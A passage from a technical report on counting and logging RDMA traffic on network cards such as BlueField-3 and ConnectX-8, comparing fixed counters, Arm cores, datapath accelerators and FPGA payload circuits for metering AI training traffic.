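| UDP | Destination port | 16 bits | The value 4791 identifies RoCE |
| UDP | Source port | 16 bits | Often varies so that switches use different paths |
| RDMA transport | Operation code | 8 bits | Separates writes, reads and acknowledgements |
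| RDMA transport | Destination queue pair | 24 bits | Identifies the receiving end |
| RDMA transport | Packet sequence number | 24 bits | Reveals gaps and repeats |
| First packet of a write | Memory address | 64 bits | Shows where the data will go |
| First packet of a write | Length of the write | 32 bits | Gives the size before the rest arrives |

Each packet carries only the receiver's queue pair number, and cards assign these numbers independently, so two cards can use the same number. A rule therefore has to match the destination address as well, and a full count of one connection takes two rules, one for each direction. The eSwitch counters that Schrötter and colleagues used record only packets and packet bytes. Counting from the length field in the first packet of each write, and ignoring the later packets, would take more flexible hardware.

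A card's manufacturer could also put the counters in the RDMA engine, which already looks up a queue pair's state when it handles a packet. *Storm* (2019), a paper on remote data structures, reports that this state takes up 375 bytes per connection. A 64-bit packet counter and a 64-bit byte counter would add 16 bytes, or about 4%, and need no separate table lookup. An outside party could not add them without the manufacturer's help.

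### Overflow and readout

An 800 Gb/s link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. At that speed, a 32-bit byte counter overflows after about 4.29 billion bytes, or 43 milliseconds. Software can correct for one overflow between readings but has no way to detect more than one, and a counter read once a second would overflow 23 times between readings. A 64-bit byte counter would take almost six years to overflow at the same speed.

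The readings take little bandwidth. A 64-byte record has room for a timestamp, both addresses, both queue pair numbers and several 64-bit totals. Sending one record per second for each of 1,000 queue pairs takes 64 kilobytes per second, about a millionth of the link's capacity. With one card for each of the 16,384 GPUs in the Llama example, the cluster would produce about 1 gigabyte of records per second, or 90 terabytes per day. Storing these records for months would be expensive, though the operator could merge old ones.

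How often to read the counters depends on what the totals are for. In a blog post on AI network telemetry, NVIDIA argues that traditional monitoring, which polls devices every few seconds or minutes, misses faults lasting milliseconds. Reading a 64-bit total late loses no bytes, only information about when they passed. One reading per second is enough to find how much a job sent in an hour, but too infrequent to show the quarter-second all-reduce in the Llama example clearly. A hundred readings per second would show it clearly but raise the output to 6.4 megabytes per second per card.

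### Table space, caches and new rules

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate from driver limits in *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* that BlueField-3 can hold up to 8 million rules. Each rule takes roughly 16 table entries of 64 bytes, so a full set occupies about 8 gigabytes. Schrötter and colleagues assumed a lower limit of about 3.9 million, based on a related NVIDIA feature. Either limit would be ample for training. A card in a ring needs only a handful of rules, and even a card with two connections to every other card in the Llama cluster would have about 33,000 queue pairs and need about 66,000 rules.

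Chang and colleagues note that the tables a meter would use also serve ordinary forwarding, tenant separation and access control, so filling them for one purpose affects the others. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v1.5.3 (2022 LTS U3)*, a program using that older version of the software reserves a fixed number of counters when it starts. A meter built that way must reserve enough for the largest number of connections it might have to track.

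An apparent fault on an older card is more worrying for verification. In the forum thread *Mellanox ConnectX-6 Dx counter action limit*, a user describes sending traffic that matched only the first of a long list of rules, yet a rule about 65,536 places further down showed the same total. Nobody had answered the post, and the fault could lie in the user's program. But a meter that silently assigns two connections the same counter is worse than one that rejects a new rule, so an inspector would want to test for this by sending known traffic through many rules.

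A table of several gigabytes doesn't fit on the chip, so the card has to cache its entries, as it does with queue-pair state. *JingZhao* (2024), which presents a framework for building prototype network cards, measured the effect of cache misses for queue-pair state. When the prototype found everything in its cache, it handled 39.2 million small operations per second. When it had to fetch the state from the server's memory, the rate fell to 13.4 million and latency rose from 2.9 to about 3.3 microseconds. Bandwidth for large transfers hardly changed, because the card fetched only 108 extra bytes for every 4,096 bytes of payload.

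A rate of 13.4 million per second would just cover full-size packets in one direction at 400 Gb/s, but not at 800. Commercial cards can hide some of this delay by working on many requests at once. *Storm* found that throughput on the ConnectX-5, an older 100 Gb/s card, levelled off at around 10,000 connections, when the cache was no longer helping at all. Ring traffic puts little strain on a cache because a few connections carry nearly all the data and their entries stay in use.

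Adding rules also takes time. Schrötter and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of up to 305 microseconds per rule on BlueField-2. NVIDIA's newer method can add millions of rules per second, according to DPDK's guide, which NVIDIA helped to write. Training jobs tend to keep their queue pairs for a long time, so even the slower rate may be acceptable. At the slower rate, loading 1,000 rules would take about 0.3 seconds, and a new queue pair could send about 30 megabytes at 800 Gb/s before its rule took effect. The port total would still include those bytes.

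### How fast are the lookups?

Schrötter and colleagues tested a BlueField-3 with two 100 Gb/s ports. The eSwitch handled at most 96.7 million small packets per second, or 92.8 million if they were larger than 64 bytes, and dropped the rest. Latency stayed constant until the load reached 90 million packets per second. Their system added 5.2 microseconds to a round trip, but it also sent each request through another machine. A counter in a card that already handles the packet would add less delay.

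The limit of 96.7 million packets per second is well below the 149 million minimum-size frames per second that a 100 Gb/s link can carry, but it is four times the full-size packet rate in one direction at 800 Gb/s. If an 800 Gb/s card had the same limit, its eSwitch could count full-size packets in both directions using half its capacity. With 1,024-byte payloads, traffic in one direction would nearly reach the limit, and traffic in both directions would far exceed it, causing the card to drop packets.

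That calculation holds only if the limit also applies to other cards. Schrötter and colleagues believed that the 400 Gb/s version of BlueField-3 has the same packet processors as theirs. But *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores* (2026) compared two BlueField-3 models and found that one answered 69% more small requests than the other, apparently because it has stronger packet-matching hardware. More importantly, both rules in *XenoFlow* had counters in every run, so the test can't show how much of the limit, if any, came from counting.

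Kozlyuk (2024), in *[net/mlx5] Performance drop with HWS compared to SWS* comes closer to such a comparison. In this mailing-list thread, Kozlyuk describes sending 64-byte packets at the full 148 million per second to a 100 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx. The card kept up when the driver built the rules in software, but with NVIDIA's newer hardware method the rate fell to 107 million for packets that matched no final rule. An NVIDIA engineer traced this to extra rules that the newer method uses to count unmatched packets. At very high rates, those rules back up the card's receive buffer.

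A counter can therefore slow a card, at least indirectly. But packets that matched a rule passing them to the server's software still arrived at 148 million per second. The rate also fell to 107 million for packets that matched a rule telling the card to drop them, and NVIDIA had found no explanation four months later. Kozlyuk repeated the drop test with a counter on the rule and got the same 107 million, so the extra counter caused no visible loss. The traffic was TCP on a 100 Gb/s card, and even 107 million per second is about 35 times the rate at which such a link can carry full-size RoCE packets.

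The diagnostic output in the thread also shows how a longer chain of lookups lowers the maximum packet rate. The card has two lookup pipes running at 430 MHz, and in the slower test each packet needed an average of 4.55 table steps, or 2.28 per pipe. Dividing 430 million by 2.28 gives a ceiling of about 189 million packets per second, and one more step per packet would lower it to about 155 million. The measured rate was lower than either, so the number of steps doesn't explain the whole loss. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Hops meaning in DOCA Flow Tune*, there is no published formula of this kind for BlueField-3. The answer recommends using the step counts only to compare one set of rules with another on the same card.

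Throughput seems to depend more on how many tables are chained together than on how many fields each rule checks. *Accelerating Stateful Network Applications with Performance Prediction on SoC SmartNICs* (2024) tested the BlueField-3 eSwitch and found that throughput fell as the chain of tables grew longer, but stayed the same when the number of matched fields rose from 1 to 16. A meter could therefore match addresses, operation code and queue pair in one table with little loss of throughput, while using a separate table for each would be slower.

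Users have reported larger slowdowns on older equipment. In the forum thread *How to improve the performance of Flow Steering on ConnectX-5?*, a user reported that one rule, which matched all UDP packets and spread them over 16 queues, cut the rate from 100 million to 54 million packets per second. NVIDIA staff suggested newer software and tuning, but nobody in the thread identified a cause. The user also complained that the performance reports for these cards contained no tests of flow rules. A later DPDK report, for release 24.07, lists tests of forwarding without packet loss, the same forwarding with virtualised ports, and the speed of a single processor core. These tests don't isolate how much a counter slows the card.

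Chang and colleagues model a BlueField-3 that checks the rate of every packet at 400 Gb/s. They assume each check touches about 56 bytes of header and stored state. At 595 million minimum-size frames per second, this comes to 267 Gb/s, below the eSwitch's 400 Gb/s capacity. But they cite that capacity rather than measure it, and their model has no separate limit on packets per second. Schrötter and colleagues' card reached only a sixth of 595 million packets per second. For full-size RoCE packets, the same 56 bytes come to about 5 Gb/s at 400 Gb/s and 11 Gb/s at 800 Gb/s, so the estimate is much safer for gradients than for small frames.

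### Cards that run P4 programs

P4 is a language for specifying which headers a device parses, which tables it consults and what it does with a match. A P4-programmable card could be useful if operators moved to a transport whose headers a fixed parser doesn't recognise. AMD's Pensando Salina 400 combines 16 Arm cores with 232 P4 processing units, and Intel's IPU E2200 has 24 Arm cores and a P4 pipeline. Chang and colleagues list both cards but give no packet rates. NVIDIA has its own P4-based language for BlueField, but Schrötter and colleagues say it has the same limits as the underlying eSwitch.

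*Accelerating Stateful Network Applications with Performance Prediction on SoC SmartNICs* measured Netronome's Agilio, an older card that runs P4 programs on many small cores instead of a fixed pipeline. With no tables, the card forwarded 31.9 million of the smallest packets per second. One table that checked one field lowered this to 25.4 million, and four such tables to 9.5 million, so the ability to run P4 does not guarantee speed. A cache that stored the result for each flow brought the rate with four tables back up to 29.2 million. Training traffic should suit such a cache because its flows are few and long-lived.

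A regulator would have trouble writing a single P4 meter that works on every card. Khalilov and colleagues point out that programs for AMD's Pensando and Broadcom's Thor Ultra depend on each vendor's compiler and pipeline stages. Someone would have to adapt and retest the meter for each product.

### Counters in use during a language-model job

Coarser counters already run alongside AI workloads. NVIDIA's blog post describes a long language-model job on Israel-1, a company supercomputer that engineers stress-test with real workloads. They expected the job to use all the available bandwidth, but its bandwidth kept dropping sharply and at irregular intervals. NetQ, NVIDIA's network-monitoring system, was collecting data from the network cards, switches and GPUs. It showed high retransmission counts on the BlueField-3 cards, and the switch counters then pointed to corrupted signals on one port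 of a spine switch (one in the fabric's upper tier). Bandwidth recovered fully when the engineers disabled the port.

This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it includes no run with monitoring turned off. It does show that NVIDIA can collect RDMA counters during a large job and still expect full bandwidth. Those counters tracked retransmissions and link errors, which are rare in a healthy network, but a separate byte total for every queue pair would need an update on every packet.

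### What makes a count wrong

Even a counter that keeps up with the link can give a misleading total. Byte counters normally leave out the preamble and the gap between packets. In Kozlyuk's test, a full 100 Gb/s link of 64-byte packets registered as 76 Gb/s. This omission may also partly explain why Schrötter and colleagues found that packets with 1,024-byte payloads only barely reached line rate, since their rate was far below the card's packet limit. With full-size RoCE packets, the counter reads 0.5% below the link speed and, because it includes headers, 1.5% above the useful data rate. An analyst who also has the packet count can easily correct for these differences.

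When a card drops packets, where the counter sits in the card affects its total. In one of Kozlyuk's slower runs, the port recorded about 151 million packets per second arriving, while the counters after the first lookups recorded 109 million. Both figures were correct, so an inspector comparing two cards would need to know which point each total came from.

Retransmissions inflate the sender's byte count. In the earlier go-back-N example with one packet in 1,000 lost, the count would be about 18% higher than the amount of new data. With selective retransmission, it would be about 0.1% higher. Trimming under MRC also inflates the count, because the sender counts each trimmed packet twice. Retransmission counters like the ones in the NetQ case let an analyst subtract the repeats.

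Some software estimates bytes from acknowledgements. The interface available to Khalilov and colleagues on ConnectX cards supplied only a running count of acknowledgements, so their program multiplied the count by the configured packet size. This works well for a gradient transfer made up almost entirely of full packets. It overstates the total by about 2% for the 20-kilobyte messages in ByteDance's recommendation system, because the last packet of each message is partly empty. For a two-byte message, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 2,000.

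Packet spraying can make counts incomplete. If the sender spreads packets across paths by changing a header field such as the UDP source port, a rule that matches on that field counts only part of a queue pair's traffic. A rule that matches on the destination address and queue pair number still works at the card, as long as the meter adds up all of the card's ports. Inside the fabric, each switch forwards only a fraction of the packets, so no single switch can count the total. NVIDIA's post describes a healthy Spectrum-X fabric as one where RoCE traffic is evenly balanced over the links between switches, so a byte total on one of those links reveals little about which machines were communicating.

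Some switches can also add gradients together. In the Llama example, each GPU sends 12.6 gigabytes per step in a ring all-reduce. If the switches do the adding, each GPU sends its 6.3 gigabytes once and receives the sum, so the card's byte counter records half as much for the same training step. The totals also stop matching across the fabric, because a switch that receives gradients from 32 GPUs may pass a single summed copy up to the next switch. An analyst who didn't know about the reduction could mistake the difference for missing records.

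## How much of the traffic can software on a network card handle?

Fixed counters can total the packets that match a rule, but they can't group the totals by job, compare this minute with the last, or single out a connection for a closer look. Those tasks need software, and a network card can have two kinds of cores to run it. General-purpose Arm cores sit beside the data path, so packets have to leave the path to reach them. Much smaller cores sit inside the card next to the RDMA hardware, which forwards the packets and sends these cores short notices about them. Memory bandwidth usually limits the Arm cores, while the small cores are mostly limited by processing time.

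### Two kinds of core

BlueField-3 has both kinds of core. Its Arm cores run Linux and process a packet only if the hardware pipeline forwards it to them (Schrötter and colleagues). The small cores belong to the datapath accelerator (DPA). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the two side by side in *Demystifying Datapath Accelerator Enhanced Off-path SmartNIC*. The table combines their results with memory figures that Chang and colleagues measured or collected.

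| | Arm cores | DPA |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 16 | 16 |
| Threads | 16 | 256, of which the 2024 driver could use 190 |
| Clock | 2.13 GHz | 1.8 GHz |
| Largest shared caches | 16 MB | 1.5 MB and 3 MB |
| Combined speed at 64-bit multiplication | 4.7 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 610 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s for data in cache, 8 Gb/s otherwise |

On the multiplication test, Chen and colleagues found that a single DPA thread was up to 26 times slower than a server core or an Arm core. The DPA compensates by running many threads at once, but this only works if the task divides easily among them. Simple packet functions that keep no record of earlier packets ran at line rate on the DPA, the Arm cores and the server's processor.

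### What the detour through the Arm cores costs

The simplest inline meter on the Arm side would store every packet in the Arm cores' memory, examine it and send it on. Each packet would be written to memory once and read once, so a 400 Gb/s link running at full rate in both directions would need 1,600 Gb/s of memory bandwidth.

In *FlexiNS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put BlueField-3's usable memory bandwidth at about 480 Gb/s for mixed reading and writing. Dividing by four gives 120 Gb/s, which matches what they measured when they built a network stack this way. The detour also increased the average time for a 64-byte test message to 10.1 microseconds, 2.2 times as long as with the card's own RDMA hardware.

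Newer hardware comes closer to the full link rate but still falls short. NVIDIA specifies a bandwidth of 275 gigabytes per second (2,200 Gb/s) for BlueField-4, so the same division gives 550 Gb/s each way on an 800 Gb/s link. If only two-thirds of the specified bandwidth is usable, as on BlueField-3, the limit is closer to 370 Gb/s.

FlexiNS, the finished system, avoids most of the memory traffic by keeping payloads away from the Arm cores. To send a packet, an Arm core writes only the header. The card's hardware fetches the payload directly from the server's memory and joins it to the header. This kept the load on Arm memory below 0.5 gigabytes per second however fast the link ran. In one test, the team added a 400 Gb/s incoming flow while the card was already sending at full speed. FlexiNS kept sending at line rate, while two designs that moved the payload through Arm memory lost 72% and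 35% of their throughput.

Incoming packets are harder to handle because the payload arrives attached to the header. In FlexiNS, the card puts each packet in the Arm cores' cache. A core reads the header, starts a hardware copy of the payload to the server, and then marks that part of the cache as free so that the processor never writes the old packet back to main memory. The cache has to hold only the data that arrives during processing. At 400 Gb/s and 10 microseconds of processing per packet, that is 500 kilobytes of the 16-megabyte cache. With 12 Arm cores on each side and 8-kilobyte writes, the receiver kept up with the link.

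FlexiNS also reached line rate with 2-kilobyte payloads, or about 23 million packets per second, which is close to the full-size packet rate at 800 Gb/s. This is encouraging for a meter, because Arm software that already builds and reads a header for each packet could add to a total at the same time. However, FlexiNS replaces the card's RDMA engine with software that occupies most or all of the Arm cores, and its latency was 1.5 times that of the hardware. Even a special mode for small messages was about 2 microseconds slower than the hardware. If every stage of the earlier 254-stage ring took 2 microseconds longer, the all-reduce would take about half a millisecond longer, or 0.2%. The tests used only two servers, connected directly to each other, so they didn't measure performance on a congested fabric.

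### Can packets go straight into the Arm cores' cache?

The receive half of FlexiNS depends on the card's ability to write into the Arm cores' cache. Intel server processors allow network cards to do this, and Chen and colleagues report that BlueField-3 does too. But Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, concluded that the feature was missing or switched off on BlueField-3. They ran the same message-handling software on a BlueField-3 and an Intel processor. The Intel processor loaded 249 megabytes from main memory during the job. The BlueField-3 loaded 153 gigabytes, which is more than 600 times as much and exceeds the 95 gigabytes the job communicated.

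A simpler test read every byte of 625 megabytes of received data. Almost none of it missed the cache on the Intel processor, compared with 30% on BlueField-3 and 48% on a Grace processor, the design NVIDIA uses in BlueField-4.

FlexiNS received at line rate with less than 0.8 gigabytes per second of memory traffic, which is hard to explain unless packets landed in the cache. FlexiNS changed about 500 lines of the driver on the Arm side and explicitly freed cache space, so different settings may explain why the two teams' results disagree. The Grace result is a reason not to assume that BlueField-4 will do better by default.

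### Results depend on who moves the payload

Wahlgren and colleagues also measured how this kind of work affects whole applications. Their software, Buddy, bundles small messages into larger packets. For each message, an Arm core reads the header, looks up the next destination and copies the message into an outgoing buffer. The test card had eight Arm cores and a 100 Gb/s link. Moving the bundling from the server to the DPU sped up three scientific and data-analysis programs by factors of 1.13 to 1.55, but slowed a fourth to 0.99 times its former speed and a fifth to 0.83 times.

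The last two programs communicated nearly twice as many bytes as they loaded from memory for their own work. The DPU had so much data to copy that its memory became the bottleneck. When another task on the DPU competed for memory, one of the programs lost 17% of its speed. Competition for the connection between the DPU and the server made little difference.

Training would gain less from the DPU than the three programs that ran faster with it. Those programs sped up because the DPU freed the server's processors for other work. In training, the GPUs do most of the computing and the card's RDMA hardware already moves the gradients, so an inline meter that copied gradients through Arm memory would add work while freeing little processor time.

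Storage tests show that the Arm cores can handle more traffic when hardware moves the data. In *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) moved the client software of DAOS, a storage system for supercomputers, from a server to a BlueField-3. For 1-megabyte transfers over RDMA, the DPU matched the server at 10 to 11 gigabytes per second with four drives. For 4-kilobyte transfers, which require the cores to issue far more requests for the same amount of data, the DPU was 20% to 40% slower.

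With TCP, the ordinary internet transport, software on the Arm cores had to process the incoming stream. Large reads from one drive reached only 1.6 to 3.1 gigabytes per second, against 5 to 6 on the server. With four drives, the DPU's reads slowed further as more tasks ran at once. Large writes could still approach 10 gigabytes per second, so the slowdown was in receiving data. Zhu and colleagues used a 100 Gb/s switch, which the large RDMA transfers nearly filled. The DPU may no longer match the server at 400 Gb/s, and these tests did not include moving the data from the DPU's memory to a GPU.

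*Palladium* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements on BlueField-2, the previous model, with a 200 Gb/s network. Transfers were slower when the Arm cores buffered the data on its way to or from the server. The paper gives two figures for the largest slowdown, a factor of 1.33 and a factor of 1.54. In the faster arrangement, programs on the server sent the DPU a 16-byte description of each transfer. An Arm core chose a queue pair and submitted the request, and the card moved the data directly between the network and the server's memory.

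This second arrangement would suit a meter well because the software learns the size and destination of each transfer before it starts, and handles requests instead of packets. At 1 megabyte per request, the 12.6 gigabytes that each GPU sends per step in the Llama example would make 12,600 requests instead of about 3 million packets. But the meter would cover all traffic only if every program submitted its transfers through the DPU. A program that can write to the card's doorbell itself, as GPU threads do in GPU-initiated transfers, would bypass the meter. Gradients usually travel through SuperNICs, so a DPU beside them would also need control over their queue pairs.

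### Looking at a few packets on the small cores

DPA cores can also examine whole packets, as long as hardware selects the packets. *XenoFlow* describes these cores as processing every packet on the default path. In the system in *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores*, however, hardware rules send matching packets to DPA threads, and the rest continue on their usual route.

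Chang and colleagues call the general method sifting. They worked it out for a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood one machine with traffic from many sources. The eSwitch measures the rate of traffic to each protected machine and sends packets to software on the DPA only when that rate is too high. The software then counts how many different sources are sending traffic. For each packet it receives, the DPA reads and writes a total of 168 bytes in its memory. On a 400 Gb/s link full of minimum-size frames, the DPA could handle a quarter of the packets if its tables fit in the 1.5-megabyte cache, but only 1% if they didn't. These figures come from a model that its developers expect to be right only to within a constant factor.

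Gradient traffic is less demanding under the same model. Twelve million full-size packets per second, at 168 bytes of memory access each, require 16 Gb/s. That is well within the 200 Gb/s available from cache but twice the 8 Gb/s available outside it, so cache size matters more than link speed. For the 33,000 queue pairs in the earlier Llama example, a 16-byte pair of counters per queue pair would take up about half a megabyte, while 64-byte records would take up 2.1 megabytes and no longer fit in cache.

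The DPA is also limited by how fast packets can reach it. Chang and colleagues measured only 44 Gb/s from the eSwitch into buffers in the DPA's own memory, enough for about one full-size packet in nine at 400 Gb/s. Placing the buffers in Arm memory allows line rate, but the payload then goes through the same memory that limited the Arm cores.

### Events instead of packets

Congestion control software doesn't need the packets themselves, so it avoids the problem of moving them. On NVIDIA's cards, the hardware RDMA engine sends and receives the data. It notifies a DPA thread when it has sent a burst, when acknowledgements or negative acknowledgements arrive, and when a congestion notification comes back from a receiver. The thread then runs a short routine, called a callback or handler, and returns a new sending rate for the queue pair. It can also request a probe to measure round-trip time.

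A metering routine that received the same events could track how much a queue pair had sent, how often the fabric reported congestion and how long packets were taking. The events include no payload or byte count, so Khalilov and colleagues had to estimate bytes from acknowledgements. The events also cover only sending, since NVIDIA offers no public interface of this kind for the receiving side. A cluster-wide total would therefore need a meter on every card that sends.

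Khalilov and colleagues built PCM, a system that lets developers write such a routine once and run it on different cards. They tested it on NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, an 800 Gb/s card with 16 DPA cores and 256 threads, 48 of which NVIDIA's software uses for congestion control by default. Under live traffic, they timed an NVIDIA routine and their PCM version of it. The original took 214 nanoseconds to handle a sent burst and request a probe, and 392 to handle the probe's return. The PCM version took 246 and 676 nanoseconds for the same steps.

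At 800 Gb/s, about 16 full-size packets pass during the longest of these calls, which fits the earlier estimate of a small core's instruction budget. The card keeps up by running many calls at once and by not making a call for every packet.

### How often can a routine run?

To find the DPA's limits, Khalilov and colleagues fed it artificial streams of events covering 192 flows. The table compares the rates that 48 threads reached with the roughly 24 million full-size packets per second that an 800 Gb/s link carries in one direction.

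| Type of routine | Calls per second | Packets per call at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion control, slowest | 9.5 million | 2.5 |
| Congestion control, fastest | 15.1 million | 1.6 |
| Choosing paths, slowest | 18.6 million | 1.3 |
| Choosing paths, fastest | 48.8 million | 0.5 |

Swift, the most demanding congestion control algorithm tested, reacted roughly once for every three 4,096-byte packets while using about a fifth of the DPA's threads. A routine that only added to a total would do less work than any of the algorithms tested, so it might well keep up with every full-size packet in one direction, though nobody measured one. The test measured how quickly the cores can run the routines, but the events did not come from an actual 800 Gb/s stream.

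How the code was written greatly affected its speed. Swift needs square roots and divisions, but the DPA has no floating-point hardware. With a standard software square root, one thread could compute only 105,000 roots per second. A better algorithm raised this to 532,000, and after the team rearranged the formulas to use multiplication, the whole routine ran more than 900,000 times per second. A metering program that calculated averages or ratios for every event would need similar optimization, but one that only added whole numbers would not.

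Adding threads increased speed less than proportionally, because the 16 threads on each core share one arithmetic unit. When all of a core's threads were in use, Swift ran at only 30% to 40% of one thread's speed multiplied by the number of threads. Spreading 64 threads over all the cores instead of filling four cores raised the total from 11.6 million to 13.5 million calls per second.

The DPA slowed only gradually as the number of flows grew. The rate fell from 11.6 million calls per second to 10.8 million as the stored state grew from about 0.9 to 1.75 megabytes, and to almost 9 million with 131,072 flows. Chen and colleagues' memory tests had shown a slowdown of up to 25 times when data outgrew the cache, but Swift spends much of each call calculating and depends less on memory. A routine that mostly updated totals scattered across memory could slow down more.

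A few very busy queue pairs may be harder to handle than many quiet ones. NVIDIA's software assigns each flow to a fixed thread, so a single queue pair can't use the other 47 threads. At 900,000 calls per second, one queue pair sending at 800 Gb/s would get one call for about every 27 packets. Large gradient transfers can create such busy queue pairs, as they did for inline software that had to keep each queue pair on one core.

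Results on other hardware suggest that the method isn't limited to NVIDIA. On a Microsoft card called 1P, with two 200 Gb/s ports, eight of 192 threads provided 12 to 46 million calls per second. Even 12 million is about the number of full-size packets that a 400 Gb/s link carries each second. Khalilov and colleagues also ran Swift on a server's main processor, inside a software transport called UCCL that makes decisions for 64-kilobyte chunks. PCM increased the average processing per chunk by 6% to 20%, but four processor threads delivered 1.56 Tb/s of useful data, the same as without PCM. Extra software work at these speeds therefore needn't slow the link, provided each decision covers enough data.

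### What happens when software falls behind

Event coalescing lets the card combine events that arrive while a thread is busy and deliver them in the next call. For example, if 42 acknowledgements arrive during one call, the hardware adds them up and passes the number 42 to the next call. Multiplying 42 by 4,096 bytes gives 172,032 bytes, the same total that 42 separate calls would have produced.

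Totals therefore stay correct when the software is slow, as long as it eventually gets its next call, but details are lost. Forty-two packets acknowledged within 2 microseconds produce the same number as 42 spread over 40 microseconds, so a meter can't show how a short burst was spread over time. PCM can also keep the smallest, largest or latest value of a measurement such as round-trip time, but it can't recover the other values. If packets take many paths and PCM stores only the latest path, the routine can't match each acknowledgement to its path.

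This suits counting better than classification. A counter that runs once every 100 packets reports the same total as one that runs on every packet, only later, but a classifier that depends on the exact gaps between packets would lose that timing information whenever the card was busy.

### Logging every decision

A governance log would probably record what the card observed, and perhaps which rate it set. Khalilov and colleagues used a diagnostic mode in their three-sender test that kept a similar kind of record. After every call, the DPA wrote out the routine's results and sent them to the server before continuing, which took several trips across PCIe.

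The senders started 30 seconds apart and later stopped in order. Each call typically received 110 to 129 acknowledgements with one sender active, 63 with two and 42 with three, yet average fairness scores stayed at 0.99 or higher in every phase.

The batches shrank because each sender was transmitting more slowly, not because the logging got faster. If every acknowledgement covers one full-size packet, the routine was called about every 40 microseconds in all three cases. Without logging, one flow at 100 Gb/s triggered a call for every four acknowledgements, or about every 1.3 microseconds. Writing a record on each call therefore made the routine run about one-thirtieth as often.

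A gap of 40 microseconds is slightly longer than the 32 to 36 microsecond delays that congestion control tolerated in the tests described earlier. This test, like those, was far smaller than a training job.

A governance log also wouldn't need a record for every call. If a card wrote one record per second for each of 1,000 queue pairs, and each record took 40 microseconds, the work would use about 0.08% of each thread's time when divided among 48 threads. Writing 100 records per second for each queue pair, the rate needed to see individual all-reduces clearly, would use about 8%. Each record would still block its thread for 40 microseconds, so a better design would save records in memory and have another thread send them. On a DPU, that memory could belong to the Arm side, which an inspector might trust more than the server.

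### Metering and congestion control on the same cores

A metering routine that shares threads with congestion control slows the sender's reactions, but simple counting would slow them only slightly. If counting added 100 nanoseconds to Swift's 1.1 microseconds, the threads would make about 8% fewer calls. A busy queue pair with a thread to itself would wait 1.2 microseconds between calls instead of 1.1, which is still far below 32 microseconds.

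Sharing becomes riskier when many queue pairs are active. If 300 of them split 9.5 million calls per second evenly, each gets a call about every 32 microseconds. If metering doubled the length of every call, that interval would grow to 63 microseconds. The harm is limited because each queue pair would send only about five full-size packets in that time if they shared an 800 Gb/s link equally. The longer interval matters more if several queue pairs suddenly start sending to the same receiver.

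The simplest remedy is to run the meter less often than the congestion control. PCM can attach more than one routine to a flow if they don't set the same controls, so a meter that only counts can run alongside the congestion control. PCM can also delay a routine until a signal has risen by a chosen amount. With a threshold of 1,000 acknowledgements, the meter would run after every 4.1 megabytes, or about 24,000 times per second at 800 Gb/s. Even at 676 nanoseconds per call, this would use 1.6% of one thread. The card would have to check the threshold more often than it runs the meter, but each check takes only a few instructions.

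Another option is to run the meter on some of the 208 threads that congestion control leaves idle by default. If the two programs ran on separate cores, they wouldn't compete for arithmetic units, although they would still share the larger caches. The card would also need a way to deliver the same events to both programs. Khalilov and colleagues didn't test a second program running beside congestion control, so the effect on performance when the card is busy is unknown.

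Separate programs would also limit the damage from mistakes. In one of Khalilov and colleagues' simulations, Swift used the DPA's built-in number format, which was too imprecise for its calculations. A set of transfers took 8.76 milliseconds instead of 2.17 and caused 1,030 retransmissions. A counting error in a separate meter would spoil the record, but if the meter shared a program with the code that sets sending rates, the error could also slow the training job. An inspector and an operator would each have reason to retest a shared program whenever the other changed it.

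## Can a device hash or inspect payloads at line rate?

Small programmable cores on a network card can keep up with headers and events, but not with the 4,096 bytes of data behind each header. Fixed circuits can keep up with that data because they process it as it streams past instead of fetching it from memory. Researchers have built a payload classifier and an encryption engine that ran at 100 Gb/s. The evidence that this would work at 400 or 800 Gb/s is mostly arithmetic and paper estimates. At any speed, an operator can make the contents unreadable by encrypting the traffic.

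### Bus width times clock rate

Inside a network chip, data travels over a bus, a set of parallel wires that carries one word each clock cycle. The throughput is the width of the bus multiplied by the clock rate. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst et al., 2025) uses a 512-bit bus at 250 MHz, which carries 128 Gb/s, enough for a 100 Gb/s link.

As in a match-action pipeline, extra stages add delay but don't reduce throughput, as long as each one accepts a new word every clock cycle. With fifty stages at 250 MHz, each word comes out 200 nanoseconds after it went in, while the next 49 words are still in the pipeline.

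A processor has to load data before it can inspect it. *FPsPIN* (Schneider, Xu and Hoefler, 2025) puts the time to read 64 bytes at about 10 nanoseconds, while a 400 Gb/s link delivers 64 bytes every 1.28 nanoseconds. Processors can overlap several reads, so this isn't a hard limit, but reading is only the first step of an inspection. Circuits also lose their advantage if they first store the data in the card's memory. *A Primer on RecoNIC* (Zhong, Kolekar and colleagues, 2023) describes a card with a "lookaside" block for jobs that need memory and a separate streaming block for jobs that process packets as they arrive.

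Streaming works best when a stage can process each word without waiting for a result from the previous one. RoCE cards already process every payload byte to compute the RDMA checksum. Heer and colleagues describe this checksum as a performance bottleneck for reprogrammable hardware. They kept up by building separate parallel circuits for full words and for the partly filled words at the ends of packets.

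### A classifier and an encryption engine at 100 Gb/s

BALBOA is an open-source RoCE engine for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Heer and colleagues ran it on an AMD card in a research cluster, where it exchanged data with ordinary NVIDIA cards through commercial switches. Like the NVIDIA cards, it filled a 100 Gb/s link with writes of 32 kilobytes or more. The 2025 paper is a preprint, and a peer-reviewed version, *RoCE BALBOA* (2026), appeared at the OSDI systems conference in July.

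The classifier is a small neural network that checks RDMA traffic for hidden executable programs. It receives a copy of each incoming payload while the main pipeline processes the packet's headers. The classifier takes 44 nanoseconds to process a 64-byte word, and a new word arrives every 4 nanoseconds, so it works on about eleven words at once. The main pipeline takes longer than 44 nanoseconds, so the result is ready before the card writes the packet to memory. The card attaches the result to the write command as a flag and can alert software, which determines the response.

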